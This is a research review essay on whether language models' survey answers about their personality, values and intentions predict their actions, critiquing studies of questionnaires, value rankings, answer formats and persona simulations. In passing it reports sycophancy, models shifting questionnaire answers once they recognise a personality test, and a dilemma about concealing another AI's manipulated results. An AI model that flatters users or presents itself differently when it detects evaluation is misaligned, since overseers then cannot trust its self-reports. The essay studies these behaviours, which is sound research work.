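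The changes in the questionnaire scores are less impressive than they look, because a model whose prompt describes it as kind and cooperative only has to repeat its instructions when a questionnaire asks about those traits. The tasks also match the personas only loosely, since a kind person doesn't have to change her view of a moral dilemma whenever someone disagrees. The result still matters to a developer who writes "be agreeable" into a system prompt and uses a questionnaire to check that it worked, because the scores would change a lot even though the model's behaviour on the task had barely changed.

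A question on the same topic as the behaviour isn't necessarily a good match either. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality written for people. The scores were moderately reliable, but they did not agree with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

### Questions about advice, compared with advice

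Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used a method called STAR to bring questions and behaviour closer together. They started with 260 statements from questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote the ones that could become statements about the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset with them became a claim that the model recommends doing so. They dropped the rest, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155.

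A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, in which a user is torn between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. For the statement that people should be oriented towards the future, a user might ask whether to put her savings into a pension or spend a year travelling. Three people checked each scenario, and Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the 2,262 out of 2,480 that all three approved. The checkers seem to have paid attention, because the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87% when the researchers secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements.

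Twenty-five models responded to each scenario 20 times. Each response could be at most two sentences long and had to recommend exactly one of the two actions. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled which action each response recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' labels for all of a sample of 100 responses. Ten people also said which action they preferred in each scenario.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the advice with the models' ratings of the statements only in scenarios where human agreement was below 70%. A model that usually recommends considering other people's views can sensibly advise against it when the other person wants something harmful, and the researchers did not want to count that as an inconsistency. This rule excludes some of the more startling advice. In one excluded scenario, a user had five minutes to book a trip to Iceland at a sale price and hadn't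 checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told them to book it, while all the human raters preferred waiting.

All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on the 1-to-7 impulsiveness scale, yet most gave the impulsive advice more than half the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that this is a stark inconsistency depends on the scale's midpoint being equivalent to giving impulsive advice 50% of the time, and there is no reason why it should be. A rating of 2 out of 7 for "I recommend acting without thinking" does not imply that the model will choose the impulsive option in a sixth of all dilemmas. How often it does so depends largely on who wrote the dilemmas and how tempting they made each option. In the scenarios used here, the impulsive option by definition received between about 30% and 70% of the human vote, so a model that recommended it 55% of the time might be no more impulsive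 than the human raters.

Repeating each scenario makes mild preferences look strong. Even when people were evenly split, the models gave the same advice in more than 91% of their responses on average, so a model that leans slightly towards acting now may recommend it nearly every time. The models were also told to choose one action. Without that instruction, most of them often said that both options were reasonable. A model that would normally tell the user to wait before deciding can't do so here unless that is one of the two actions. The figures describe what models advise when a user insists on a choice, as some do, but they may overstate how impulsive the models' ordinary advice is.

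The questions and the behaviour both concerned advice, so this is a fair way to check whether models can describe how they advise people. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent with a booking tool and a budget would buy the trip.

The evidence on ordering is more convincing because it doesn't depend on where the middle of the scale falls. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice than models that rated themselves lower. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, it did not consistently give more advice that fitted the statement, and for several traits the trend was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret the negative trends as no relationship, not as a stable reverse one. The relationship was weaker still when they included the scenarios where people mostly agreed.

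Even so, the statements and the actions corresponded only in part. "I recommend that a person should be future oriented" is about the right kind of act, but it leaves out the details that make the dilemma difficult, such as the user's age, her savings and how much she wants to travel. The human checkers confirmed that each action was evidence for or against the statement, but not that the statement was detailed enough to predict the choice.

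### Matched questions in the same and separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, kept that paper's tasks but changed the questions. They based the new questions on the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's attitude to an act, the social pressure she feels and how much control she thinks she has shape her intention, which leads to the act. Each model rated from 1 to 7 its agreement with three or four statements about each of these.

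Each statement was about one of two policies in a specific task: avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game, and relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain in the sycophancy task. Eleven models answered under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gave 54 pairs of answers and behaviour for each model and task. In one condition the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation, and in the other it began in a new one. The prompts did not tell the model to be consistent.

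The table gives the average correlation within models between answers and behaviour, for the best-performing personality trait and for a matched question. The matched question was about attitude in the honesty task and intention in the others. Positive values mean the relationship was in the expected direction.

| Task | Personality trait, same conversation | Matched question, same conversation | Personality trait, separate conversations | Matched question, separate conversations |
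|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Social bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.66 |

When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the matched questions predicted behavior far better than personality traits did on the first three tasks. Their average correlation was 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as reaching the human level. That comparison is generous, because the human figure of 0.47 comes from differences between people, while the 0.40 comes from repeated runs of the same model under two policies. The 0.40 also excludes the social bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25.

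The correlation for sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire and the dilemmas were in separate conversations, because answering the questionnaire had changed the behaviour. Models that hadn't answered a questionnaire gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas. They gave in on about 0% after a questionnaire about independent judgement and on 43% after one about deferring. Even the general personality questionnaire reduced the rate to 17%.

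The models also differed widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.75 in shared conversations and 0.65 in separate ones, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.38 and 0.66. For the other nine models, the correlation in separate conversations was negative or indistinguishable from zero. Qwen3-235B, the only model clearly above chance in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 in shared conversations to −0.14 in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even when its answers were still in the conversation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a matched question that predicts one model's actions will predict another's, even if both models come from the same company.

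### Does closer correspondence explain the improvement?

Kocielnik and colleagues matched the questions more closely, but they also changed how they scored behaviour. For the matched questions, the score measured how well the behaviour fitted the policy that the question was about. Suppose a model gives in to the user on 30% of dilemmas. Its behaviour then scores about 70 for the policy of independent judgement and about 30 for the policy of deferring. If the model also rates independence higher than deferring, the correlation is positive, even if small changes in its ratings have nothing to do with small changes in its behaviour. The personality questionnaire wasn't about any policy, so this scoring could not raise its correlation with behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it on the grounds that they wanted to test specificity.

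Except in the card game, the results form two clusters, one for each policy, with little sign of a relationship within either. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether a model gave the higher rating to the policy that its behaviour fitted better. That is useful, but it is closer to one comparison per model than to 54.

As a check, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the change in a model's rating between the two policies with the change in its behaviour in each setting. These changes correlated at 0.46 in the card game, stronger than the original 0.22, and at −0.02 for sycophancy. The researchers do not think the check is meaningful for honesty, where the two policies aren't opposites. The card game therefore provides the best evidence that specific questions can track specific behaviour. But the questionnaire was still in the conversation when the models played, so the wording of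 the policy may have influenced both the ratings and the play. The models turned over an average of 18.9 cards after questions about seeking gains and 8.1 after questions about avoiding losses.

The scoring also helps explain the odd correlation of −0.59 for social bias, which seems to mean that the more a model intends to avoid bias, the more biased it is. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias can backfire, but there may be a simpler explanation. The models' word-matching was strongly stereotyped and hardly changed regardless of the questionnaire. If a model rates unbiased matching above quick, intuitive matching, its unchanging behaviour will fit the policy it rates lower. That alone produces a negative correlation, even if good intentions don't make the bias worse. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared changes between the two policies, the correlation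 was slightly positive, at 0.16.

### How much mismatched questions account for

In shared conversations, replacing the best personality trait with a matched question raised the correlation by an average of about 0.39 across the card game, sycophancy and honesty. In separate conversations, the relevant case for predicting an agent that has not just been surveyed, the average gain was about 0.15. Nearly all of that gain came from honesty, where the correlation rose by 0.46. It rose by 0.07 in the card game and fell by 0.09 for sycophancy. The honesty gain was concentrated in three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 on that task, while seven others had 0.15 or less.

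Mismatched questions are therefore a good explanation for why personality questionnaires in particular do so badly, but they account for only a modest part of the gap in these experiments. That share also varies too much between tasks and models for a single percentage to be meaningful. Mannekote and colleagues added the Trust Game's rules to their questions and did not close the gap, which also suggests that mismatched questions are only a modest part of the explanation.

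Some of the remaining gap could come from measurement. In the card game, ratings from the shared and separate conversations correlated at only 0.23, and the numbers of cards turned over at 0.41. If we treat those figures as rough reliabilities, we would expect even a perfect underlying relationship to produce a correlation of only about 0.31, so the observed 0.12 doesn't rule out a moderate one. The matched questions also asked how far a model agreed with a policy. Asking what it would do with a particular hand of cards, or how often it would give in to a user, would have been closer to the tasks.

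Noise is a poor explanation for the social bias result, because the models' behaviour in shared and separate conversations correlated at 0.98. The question was about the task the models were doing, yet for eight of the 11, ratings and behaviour were significantly related in the wrong direction. The models may not have recognised their word-matching as biased, just as a person might say they intend to be fair and then pair "nurse" with "she" because that pairing is more common. In that case, the researcher would see the question and the action as concerning the same preference, but the model would have answered about a more obvious kind of bias than the one the task measured.

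## How the answer format changes the measured gap

A question about the right act can still get a misleading answer if the model has to pick from unsuitable options. Suppose a researcher asks the payment agent, "Which matters more, privacy or fairness?" and accepts only one of the two words. She will record a preference even if the agent has none, or if its choice depends on whose privacy is at stake. If the agent answers "privacy" and then favours fairness in a task, she may report a gap between survey and action that exists only because she didn't offer "it depends" as an answer.

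### What forced choice does to "no preference"

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons a person may have no decisive answer. The person may be indifferent because nothing important favours either option, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Or they may be conflicted because strong reasons favour both, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 other people. The paper's mathematical model is about people, but language models raise the same problem, because a forced answer looks the same whether it came from indifference, conflict, missing information or a firm preference.

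A model's answer depends on other factors when the content of the options doesn't determine it. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that models favour particular option labels, such as A, regardless of the options' content. Swapping the options and averaging the results corrects for this preference, but not for cues that move with an option.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a cue in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They had five models play a user who either liked or disliked risk, then choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. The prompt also said that the user had no consistent leaning towards bright or muted colours, and the models reported this correctly when asked. Yet changing only the unrelated trait moved the choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of 477 tests of this kind, depending on the model. When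 the prompt instead gave the user a definite preference, the choice moved that far in at most 3.6% of tests.

Someone who is indifferent can still pick the tangerine case every day, so doing so doesn't contradict a survey answer of "no preference". But a researcher who took those choices to show a preference would find a gap between the survey answer and the action, even though the survey answer was right.

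Forcing a yes-or-no answer can also hide a condition. Gu and colleagues compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in context. Asked to answer yes or no to whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, GPT-4.1 answered yes. It then had an autonomous car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation from the principle the model had endorsed. However, the model had endorsed sacrificing one person, not two, and "it depends on the numbers" would have been consistent with both choices.

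The format can also affect the size of the deviation. Let q be the share of general answers that favour a principle and p the share of choices in context that follow it. Gu and colleagues report the absolute deviation, |p − q|, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two options is

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 are both absolute deviations of 0.4, but the KL divergence is 0.51 for the first and 0.37 for the second. KL divergence grows without limit as q approaches 1 while p stays fixed below 1. A yes-or-no question can push q towards 0 or 1 even if the model leans only slightly, so the question format alone can produce a large KL divergence. GPT-4.1's KL divergence averaged 0.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 0.42, although their absolute deviations were almost the same. Gu and colleagues conclude that context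 has a deeper influence on GPT-4.1's principles, but more extreme answers to the general questions could also explain the difference.

Gu and colleagues also tested a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions despite the instruction to choose. They left it out of the comparison, so their results cover only models that followed that instruction. Claude did take sides in the concrete scenarios. The researchers suspect that its training taught it to avoid committing to general principles, in which case its neutral answers did not reflect indifference.

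### LitmusValues: ranking values by wins and losses

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used forced choice for both the survey and the test of behavior in a larger evaluation called LitmusValues. They drew 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles for their models. Each survey question had a model choose between two values, for example by asking which was more important to uphold. They asked about every pair in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions.

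For the other side of the comparison, Chiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand each of 1,040 short questions about risky AI behaviour into ten detailed dilemmas, then used a random sample of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds that another AI, which is developing treatments for incurable diseases, has manipulated its test results. Reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action, such as truthfulness for reporting the manipulation and protection for concealing it. Human raters scored how well the labelled values supported the actions in 150 dilemmas, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

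When a model chooses an action, the values behind it each score a win over the values behind the other action. Chiu and colleagues turn these results into Elo ratings, a system originally designed for chess players. In the standard version, a value with rating R_A has an expected score against a value with rating R_B of

E = 1 / [1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)]

After each contest, a value's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected score, and K controls how much ratings change. If K is 32, a value gains 16 points for beating an equally rated one and about 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher. Chiu and colleagues sorted the final ratings into a ranking from 1 to 16 and compared it with the survey ranking.

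The Spearman correlation between a model's ranking of 16 values in the survey and its ranking of them in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the survey and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be about 0.5 away from zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the minus signs mean little. Still, the survey rankings were clearly poor predictors of the dilemma rankings.

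Part of the reason may be that each action in a dilemma usually supports several values, and all of them get credit when the model chooses it. If the action that protects privacy also tends to be the lawful or honest one, privacy will rise in the ranking even if it has little influence on the model's choices.

The survey answers also varied with the wording of the questions. Chiu and colleagues measured how well the rankings from the five wordings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.55 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.63 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.76 and 0.69 for rankings from five different kinds of dilemma. They conclude that choices in dilemmas are the more reliable measure. But we would also expect inconsistent survey answers if many of the questions forced the models to choose between values they didn't rank.

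### Adding a neutral option

lydianottingham criticised Chiu and colleagues for comparing rankings in only two models, then helped to write *Mind the Gap*, which compares them in 24. Mahajan and colleagues kept the 16 values and the 3,000 dilemmas but added a second format, in which a model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended. They ran every model at temperature zero, at which a slight lean towards one option comes out as a firm choice. Before ranking the values, they discarded all the neutral answers.

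They compared three combinations of formats:

- Two options in both the survey and the dilemmas, as in LitmusValues. The correlations varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2.
- A neutral option in the survey only. The correlations rose markedly across models, and Llama-3.1-405B's reached about 0.7.
- A neutral option in both. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

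Between 48% and 100% of each model's survey answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, the Llama models usually still chose an action, while some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly every case. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

An invented example shows how the format can have this effect. Suppose a model's choices in dilemmas rank privacy first, then honesty, care and creativity, and it gives these survey answers:

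| Pair | With a neutral option | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or honesty | Equal | Honesty |
| Privacy or care | Privacy | Privacy |
| Privacy or creativity | Depends | Creativity |
| Honesty or care | Equal | Care |
| Honesty or creativity | Honesty | Honesty |
| Care or creativity | Care | Care |

In the forced survey, honesty and care win two comparisons each, and privacy and creativity win one each. The correlation between this ranking and the one from the dilemmas is zero. If the researcher allows neutral answers and discards them, privacy and honesty each win their only comparison, care wins one of two, and creativity loses both of its comparisons. The correlation rises to 0.95, although the model's preferences are the same, because the forced survey mixed three arbitrary answers with three meaningful ones.

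Now suppose the model can also be neutral in the dilemmas, and it takes a side in only two, choosing care over privacy in one and creativity over honesty in the other. Care and creativity then tie for first, and the resulting ranking has a correlation of −0.94 with the better survey ranking. The researcher would report, based on two decisions, that the model does nearly the opposite of what it says.

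### Does a neutral option reveal the real preferences?

Mahajan and colleagues argue that the neutral option filters out weak preferences and leaves strong ones, which predict choices better. Their results partly support this. Discarding answers at random would usually lower a correlation by leaving less data, so a rise suggests that the remaining answers were more informative.

However, the correlation of 0.7 leaves out the comparisons that the models withdrew, which were about half of the total or more, so it doesn't show that the survey predicts most of the models' choices. A company that wants to know how an agent will trade privacy against care can't predict that from an answer of "it depends", even if the answer is honest.

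Discarding answers can also distort the ranking. A value that wins its only decisive comparison has a win rate of 100%, which ranks it above a value that has won 13 of 15. Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers because keeping them would create too many ties to rank the values, but they also say that researchers should model such answers explicitly. One way would be to count an "it depends" answer about privacy and care as a correct prediction if the model chooses privacy in some dilemmas and care in others.

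The wording of the questions may have changed along with the answer options. The questions with a neutral option asked which value should generally take priority when two values conflict, while some of the original LitmusValues questions asked which value the model leans towards. Mahajan and colleagues don't make clear whether their forced survey used the new wording. If it didn't, some of the improvement may have come from the new wording rather than the neutral option.

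Models also differ in how readily they use such an option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on selection problems that allowed the answer "none of the above". When that was the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. So a model that rarely gives neutral answers doesn't necessarily have clear preferences. Likewise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's neutral answers to Gu and colleagues didn't show that it lacked preferences.

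The dilemmas are vignette choices, so even the 0.7 describes only how well general answers predict answers about particular cases. It is unknown whether a neutral option would help predict tool calls. An agent often has to act one way or the other. For example, closing an account without a refund is itself a choice. A forced dilemma is the better comparison in those cases. In other cases the agent can stop and ask the user, which a forced dilemma doesn't allow.

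### Giving a model its own ranking

As described earlier, agreement improved for only a few small models when Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking, taken from the survey with a neutral option, in its system prompt. The prompt defined all 16 values and told the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and always choose the action whose value ranked higher. This reminder might have closed the gap if the models had clear priorities but failed to apply them.

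The prompt may work less well when there are more values to rank. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, in which a similar prompt improved alignment with a target ranking by about 23% for three values but only about 4% for six. Mahajan and colleagues' prompt also reintroduced the problem that the neutral option was supposed to solve, because a model that had called two values equal, or said that it depended, was now told to put one strictly above the other. For a model with mostly neutral answers, much of the ranking was based on only a few comparisons. The prompt's failure is therefore good evidence that it doesn't fix the gap, but weak evidence that models can't act on priorities they really have.

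### When two surveys disagree

A researcher can also get conflicting answers without observing any action, by asking about one preference in two ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two offers.

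The answers should fit together. Suppose the person would pay up to $200 for hotel A, which costs $150, and up to $260 for hotel B, which costs $180. Hotel A leaves her $50 better off and hotel B $80, so B could cost $30 more before she stopped preferring it. In general, if U is the most she would pay for an item, x and y are the items, and p and q their prices, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

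Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate contexts and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two ways of asking gave results that differed by more than sampling noise would explain in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons. They clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, so a program shopping for the person would have bought a different item depending on how it asked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, with six.

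Ford and colleagues also checked whether answers to the second type of question were consistent with each other, by comparing a direct answer about two offers with the sum of two answers that went through a third offer. The direct answer and the sum disagreed less often for every model, in 6% to 69% of comparisons, and generally by less. This suggests that changing the type of question itself added some disagreement.

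The percentages depend partly on how noisy the answers were. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest clear disagreements, but when Ford and colleagues fitted one set of values to all its answers about hotels, the typical error was 45% of the price, the worst of any model. Its answers probably varied too much for individual differences to stand out. The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever she buys, which ignores the effect of a tight budget. The models were judging a described person's preferences instead of their own, so the size of the disagreement may not be the same for questions about how an agent would act.

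Other comparisons of formats give mixed results. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy*, switching between free-form and multiple-choice answers made a clear difference in about half of the tests where the information given didn't settle the preference. *GYROval* (2026) reviews one study in which cultural patterns in models' answers became stronger without fixed options, and another in which multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent. Researchers have no standard correction for every forced-choice survey.

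Before claiming a survey-action gap, a researcher needs to measure how much the results of two reasonable surveys differ. Suppose the payment agent's forecasts differ from its refund rates by an average of 20 percentage points. If asking the question another way changes the forecasts by 18 points, the gap may come mostly from the choice of question. If it changes them by only three points and both sets of forecasts differ from the refund rates by about 20, the gap is much more convincing.

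The same check applies to rankings. Llama-3.1-405B's two survey rankings correlated at about 0.2 and 0.7 with its ranking from the dilemmas. Given those figures, the two survey rankings can't correlate with each other at more than about 0.84, and the true figure could be far lower. A researcher who ran only one of the surveys would have called the model either inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on which one.

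### Rating scales and socially desirable answers

Rating scales let a model express a weak preference or none, but they also let it give itself a good score on everything. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found it in every model they tested for *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They used a 100-item personality questionnaire with a five-point scale and varied the number of items per prompt. With 20 items per prompt instead of one, GPT-4 rated itself more extraverted, open, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

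The likely reason is that models recognize the test when they see a batch of items. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items. Wording every item in the negative reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree with statements may explain some of the shift but not all of it.

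Increasing the number of items in a prompt from one to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations but Llama 2's by only 0.18, so the number of items could change which model appears more agreeable.

Salecha and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023, but newer models also change their ratings a great deal when told to make a good impression. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 personas with known personalities. Each persona filled in a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On a seven-point rating scale, all nine models shifted significantly in the desirable direction on all five traits.

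Okada and colleagues then presented the same 60 statements in pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were about equally desirable, so neither was the obvious choice for someone trying to impress. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format was somewhat worse at recovering the personalities the researchers had assigned, though it also collected only 30 answers instead of 60.

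This experiment shows how much each format lets a model distort its answers when instructed to, not how much models do so unprompted. It also doesn't contradict the case for neutral options, because the models rated which of two statements was more accurate on a seven-point scale, and a persona with no clear lean could answer near the middle. LitmusValues offered no middle option and did not match the values for how good they sound.

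Vignettes can also draw socially desirable answers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and 11 open-weight models descriptions that varied several attributes at once, a method that helps hide a study's purpose from people. In one task, respondents played a landlord and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, the German participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The six models trained to follow instructions rated the two groups about the same or rated trans women up to 0.15 points higher.

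The same models showed bias on other tasks, although that result alone would suggest that they have no bias against trans people, or a slight bias in their favour. They tended to pick the stereotypical answer when a question named two people without giving enough information to choose between them. They also wrote more toxic continuations of Wikipedia passages about African Americans than of passages about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger the approving responses that models learned in training. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the tasks covered overlapping but not identical groups.

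A questionnaire and a vignette could agree closely because both prompt the model to give the approved answer. A researcher who counted the vignette as an action would then find almost no gap between the model's survey answers and its actions, even if the model treated members of a group differently in a task that never named the group.

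## Whether an agent in a role acts as it says the role would

A researcher can have one model play hundreds of people and question it in each role before it acts. The choice of question affects what the researcher learns. For example, a prompt might tell a model that it is Ruth, a 68-year-old retired teacher with a small pension, who has $10 and moves first in the Trust Game. The researcher could ask the model, as Ruth, what she prefers, what she will do, or what people like her do.

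| Question | Ruth's answer | What would show that the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What do you prefer? | "I'd rather share than keep everything." | No single transfer, though a long record of keeping everything would count against it |
| What will you do? | "I'll send $3." | Ruth sends a different amount |
| What do people like you do? | "Retired teachers send about $6." | A different average across many retired teachers |

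All three answers can be correct even though they seem to imply different amounts. Ruth may like sharing and still send only $3 because she doubts a stranger will pay her back, and she may be less trusting than most retired teachers. If she sends $8, only her forecast is wrong.

The third question is also ambiguous, because "retired teachers" could mean real people or the characters this model plays. Only the second meaning is about the model's own behavior.

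### Predicting how fifty personas will play

Mannekote and colleagues asked the third question without giving the model a role, so it answered as an observer. In a separate experiment, they asked personas the second question. They used Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, where "B" stands for billion parameters. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

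For the third question, they asked about one attribute at a time, such as age, in three ways:

- The model, addressed as a researcher who studies trust, ranked the age groups by how trusting they are. The prompt didn't mention the game.
- The model gave the same ranking after reading the rules of the game.
- The model read the rules and estimated how many dollars each group would send on average, and how much the amounts would vary, imagining 100 people per group.

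The same model then played one round as each of 50 personas, always as the Trustor with $10. For each of nine attributes, Mannekote and colleagues compared the predicted order of the groups with their actual order by average amount sent. The table gives the median rank correlation.

| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, without the rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
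| Rank by trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Adding the rules halved the median for two of the models. The dollar question did slightly better than the better of the two trust questions for Gemma, no better for Llama 70B and much worse for Llama 8B. These medians give little support to Mannekote and colleagues' conclusion that asking for dollars gives more accurate rankings because it mirrors the task.

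Some of these correlations could be due to chance. US citizenship has only two levels, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. Llama 8B's went from 1 to −1 when the question changed to dollars because two predicted averages swapped places. An attribute with three levels can only give 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and random guessing reaches 0.5 or better half the time. Four of the nine attributes had two or three levels. A model that ranked every group at random would get a median of at least 0.5 about one time in eight, so the results for Llama 70B are weak evidence that it could predict its own personas at all. Random ranking would rarely produce a median of 0.80.

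Fifty personas is also a small sample. With five levels of education, each level has only about ten personas, and those ten differ in age, politics and personality. Some of the observed orderings would probably change with another 50 personas.

A different problem with the dollar question was that the predicted differences between groups were too large. In a sample answer, the model estimated that extremely liberal people would send $6.50 on average, slightly liberal people $5.50, slightly conservative people $4.50 and extremely conservative people $3.50. The variance between those averages is 1.25. The model's estimates of the spread within each group give an average within-group variance of about 4.15. Politics should therefore explain 1.25/(1.25 + 4.15), or about 23%, of the variation in the amounts sent. For openness, the predicted and observed shares differed by at least 54 percentage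 points in all three models.

The wording of the question may explain part of this overestimate. The model had to imagine an experiment that controls for other factors, where openness would explain more of the remaining variation. In the actual experiment, the 50 personas differed in everything at once, so a model's estimate could be right for the imagined experiment but too high for the actual one.

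### Putting the model's beliefs into the role

Mannekote and colleagues also tried to make the personas act on the model's beliefs. They listed those beliefs in the prompt for the game, for example that people aged 30 to 44 are more trusting than people aged 45 to 64. For comparison, they used altered lists whose rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.80 or 0.20. The table shows how well the personas' behaviour matched the model's beliefs or, where the list was altered, the altered beliefs.

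| List in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own beliefs | about 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered beliefs | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the Llama models had simply obeyed the list, they would have followed the altered lists as closely as their own. Perhaps their own beliefs matched tendencies they already had, and the list strengthened those tendencies. But Llama 8B followed the heavily altered list more closely than the slightly altered one, which is hard to explain except as noise. The same noise could have inflated its result of 1.00.

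Such a list would also be hard for a persona to use. It might rank Ruth low for her age and high for her education, without showing how to combine the two or how many dollars either is worth. In the sample list, the line on family background labels the groups "1s", "2s" and so on, so a persona who grew up with grandparents couldn't tell which group it was in. Seeing their own ranking of values also didn't help most models without a role.

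A researcher who wants older people to be more generous in a simulation therefore can't assume that telling the model so will work, and has to run the personas to check.

### Forecasts over six rounds

In the experiment on the second question, a persona predicted how much it would send in each of six rounds and then played them, starting each round with a fresh $10. The Trustee followed a fixed rule, returning at most $1, $3 or $5 depending on the version. For most combinations of model and Trustee, the predictions were less accurate in the sixth round than in the first. The exceptions were Llama 8B against the $3 and $5 Trustees, where the error stayed flat or fell slightly.

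The published prompts described the Trustee's rule to the forecaster but showed the player only what had happened in earlier rounds. This difference should matter most in the first round, before the player has seen the Trustee return anything, so it doesn't easily explain errors that grow later. The errors more likely grew because each round influenced the next in ways the forecaster didn't predict.

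Mannekote and colleagues print the forecasts of one persona, a 25-year-old Catholic man from Arkansas who is conscientious and open to experience. Against the Trustee who returned up to $5, he expected to send $0, $3, $3, $0, $0 and $0. He gave the same forecast against the Trustee who returned at most $1. Sending $2 to the first Trustee would have made him a $3 profit every round, while the second could never return more than he sent. To explain his fourth forecast, he said that the Trustee had consistently returned $5, then complained that he had not received any money back. With reasoning this muddled, a forecast could be wrong even if the persona played perfectly consistently.

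Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might forecast better, but they didn't test any.

### When the role is only a country

Shen and colleagues varied the country instead of describing individuals. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, and asked models about 56 values in each combination. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed each value and one that went against it. For example, when asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. Actions written for that value include deciding which doctors the whole family will see.

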